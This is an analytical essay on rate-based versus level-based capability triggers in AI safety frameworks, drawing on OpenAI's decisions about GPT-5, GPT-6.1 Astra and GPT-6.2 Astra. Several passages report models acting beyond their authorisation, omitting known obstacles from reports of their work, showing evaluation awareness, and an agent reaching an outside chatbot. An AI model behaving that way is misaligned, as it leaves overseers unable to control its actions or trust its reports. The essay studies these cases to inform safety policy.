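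Even with more data, a rising success rate may reflect a change in the tasks rather than better agents. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team delegates equal numbers of these tasks, the average is 52%. If it moves to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to 68% although the agents haven't improved. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better.

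Uncertainty about the cause matters most for responses aimed at one cause. Restricting the use of AI in research would achieve little if a larger training run produced the jump. Stronger security and more testing make sense either way. To narrow down the cause, Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether benchmarks of AI research skills have also sped up, and whether the computing power used for training or experiments shows a break at the same time. A critic can fairly object that without a known cause, nobody can say whether the faster pace will last, which affects how much harm a response would prevent.

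Companies can game level triggers too, but rate triggers give them more opportunities to do so. Using a fixed baseline and comparing each model with every eligible predecessor removes some of these opportunities. Delayed launches are harder to prevent, because dating a model by its first internal use requires auditing the company's records.

Painter's account of why level triggers appeal to companies suggests another objection, which is that expensive automatic responses to a rate trigger are harder to agree on. People who think dangerous capabilities are far away can accept a level trigger, because it will require nothing if they are right. They have less reason to accept a rate trigger, which can fire while every model is still harmless.

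### The argument for rate triggers

The case for acting on a rate of change rests on two premises:

1. Safeguards take time to build, so waiting for certainty is costly when progress is fast.
2. Fast progress is dangerous whatever its cause.

In the earlier example, the cumulative-sum rule took six months to detect a doubled pace. By then the company had gained about 8 points more than it would have at its old pace, equal to half a year of normal progress. With the larger measurement error, detection took ten months, and the extra gain was about 14 points.

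Acting early also has drawbacks. If three out of four apparent doublings were false, as in the example, a company that halted training after every one would usually be halting for no reason. The risk of waiting is therefore a much stronger reason to begin testing and safeguard work early than to halt automatically. It would justify a halt at a low probability only if the harm would be very large or irreversible, which some people believe about automated AI research.

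Anterola and colleagues argue that speed itself is a danger because defences against misuse may not keep up with the threats that newer models create, and because those models may become harder to understand. Faster progress may also help defenders if they get the new models first and can use them to repair software. That works better in cybersecurity than in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even if AI designs it in a day.

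A fast-rising index also doesn't show that dangerous abilities are rising equally fast. Gasser and colleagues warn that a single score can hide parts that are moving in opposite directions. If programming scores account for most of a jump, stronger cybersecurity tests are a sensible response, but the jump is a poor reason to tighten biological safeguards.

### What has driven OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI has several times treated a model as High capability without proof that it had reached that level. In July 2025 it applied the High biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other tools, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5, released the next month, as another precautionary case. They report that it scored about 41% on a test of practical virology knowledge,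 compared with about 22% for human experts.

Both decisions were based on a judgement about a level. They fit the cost-based rule well, because the possible harm was enormous and the company could still sell the product with safeguards. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. But a precaution like this can last indefinitely. In April 2026, OpenAI kept the High classification for GPT-5.5 while describing the model's biological help as "modest".

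OpenAI also based its Critical cybersecurity classification of GPT-6 Astra on the model's level of capability, this time with confirmation after the early warning. It concluded that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said safety involved a trade-off. According to Mint, the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

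Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of authorised scope and honest reporting. The decline seems to have supported the decision rather than triggered it, since Jain referred to a bar, not a rate of change. OpenAI then had to judge the trade-off to decide whether the model was good enough. Without the scores and their margins of error, outsiders can't tell whether the decline was larger than noise. Even a fairly uncertain decline could justify the delay, because OpenAI can launch a model later but can't undo what a released agent has done.

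OpenAI's pause in training the same month was prompted by a single incident rather than by the level or trend of a metric. After the agent reached the outside chatbot, the company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. Making the end of a pause depend on a repair makes sense after an incident with a known cause, but a trend rarely has a single fault to repair.

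OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose findings the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas of weakness that had stopped GPT-6.1. A rule that required every model to at least match its last released predecessor on every test would therefore have blocked GPT-6.2 too. OpenAI must have used a lower bar or decided that a smaller decline was acceptable.

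GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. Greater awareness makes the scores weaker evidence of good behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour in real use has got worse.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI again based its decision on a level of capability, although it now also measures the pace of progress. On its own version of the ECI, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of about 1.2 is only a rough comparison because the indices and periods differ, but it is far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold.
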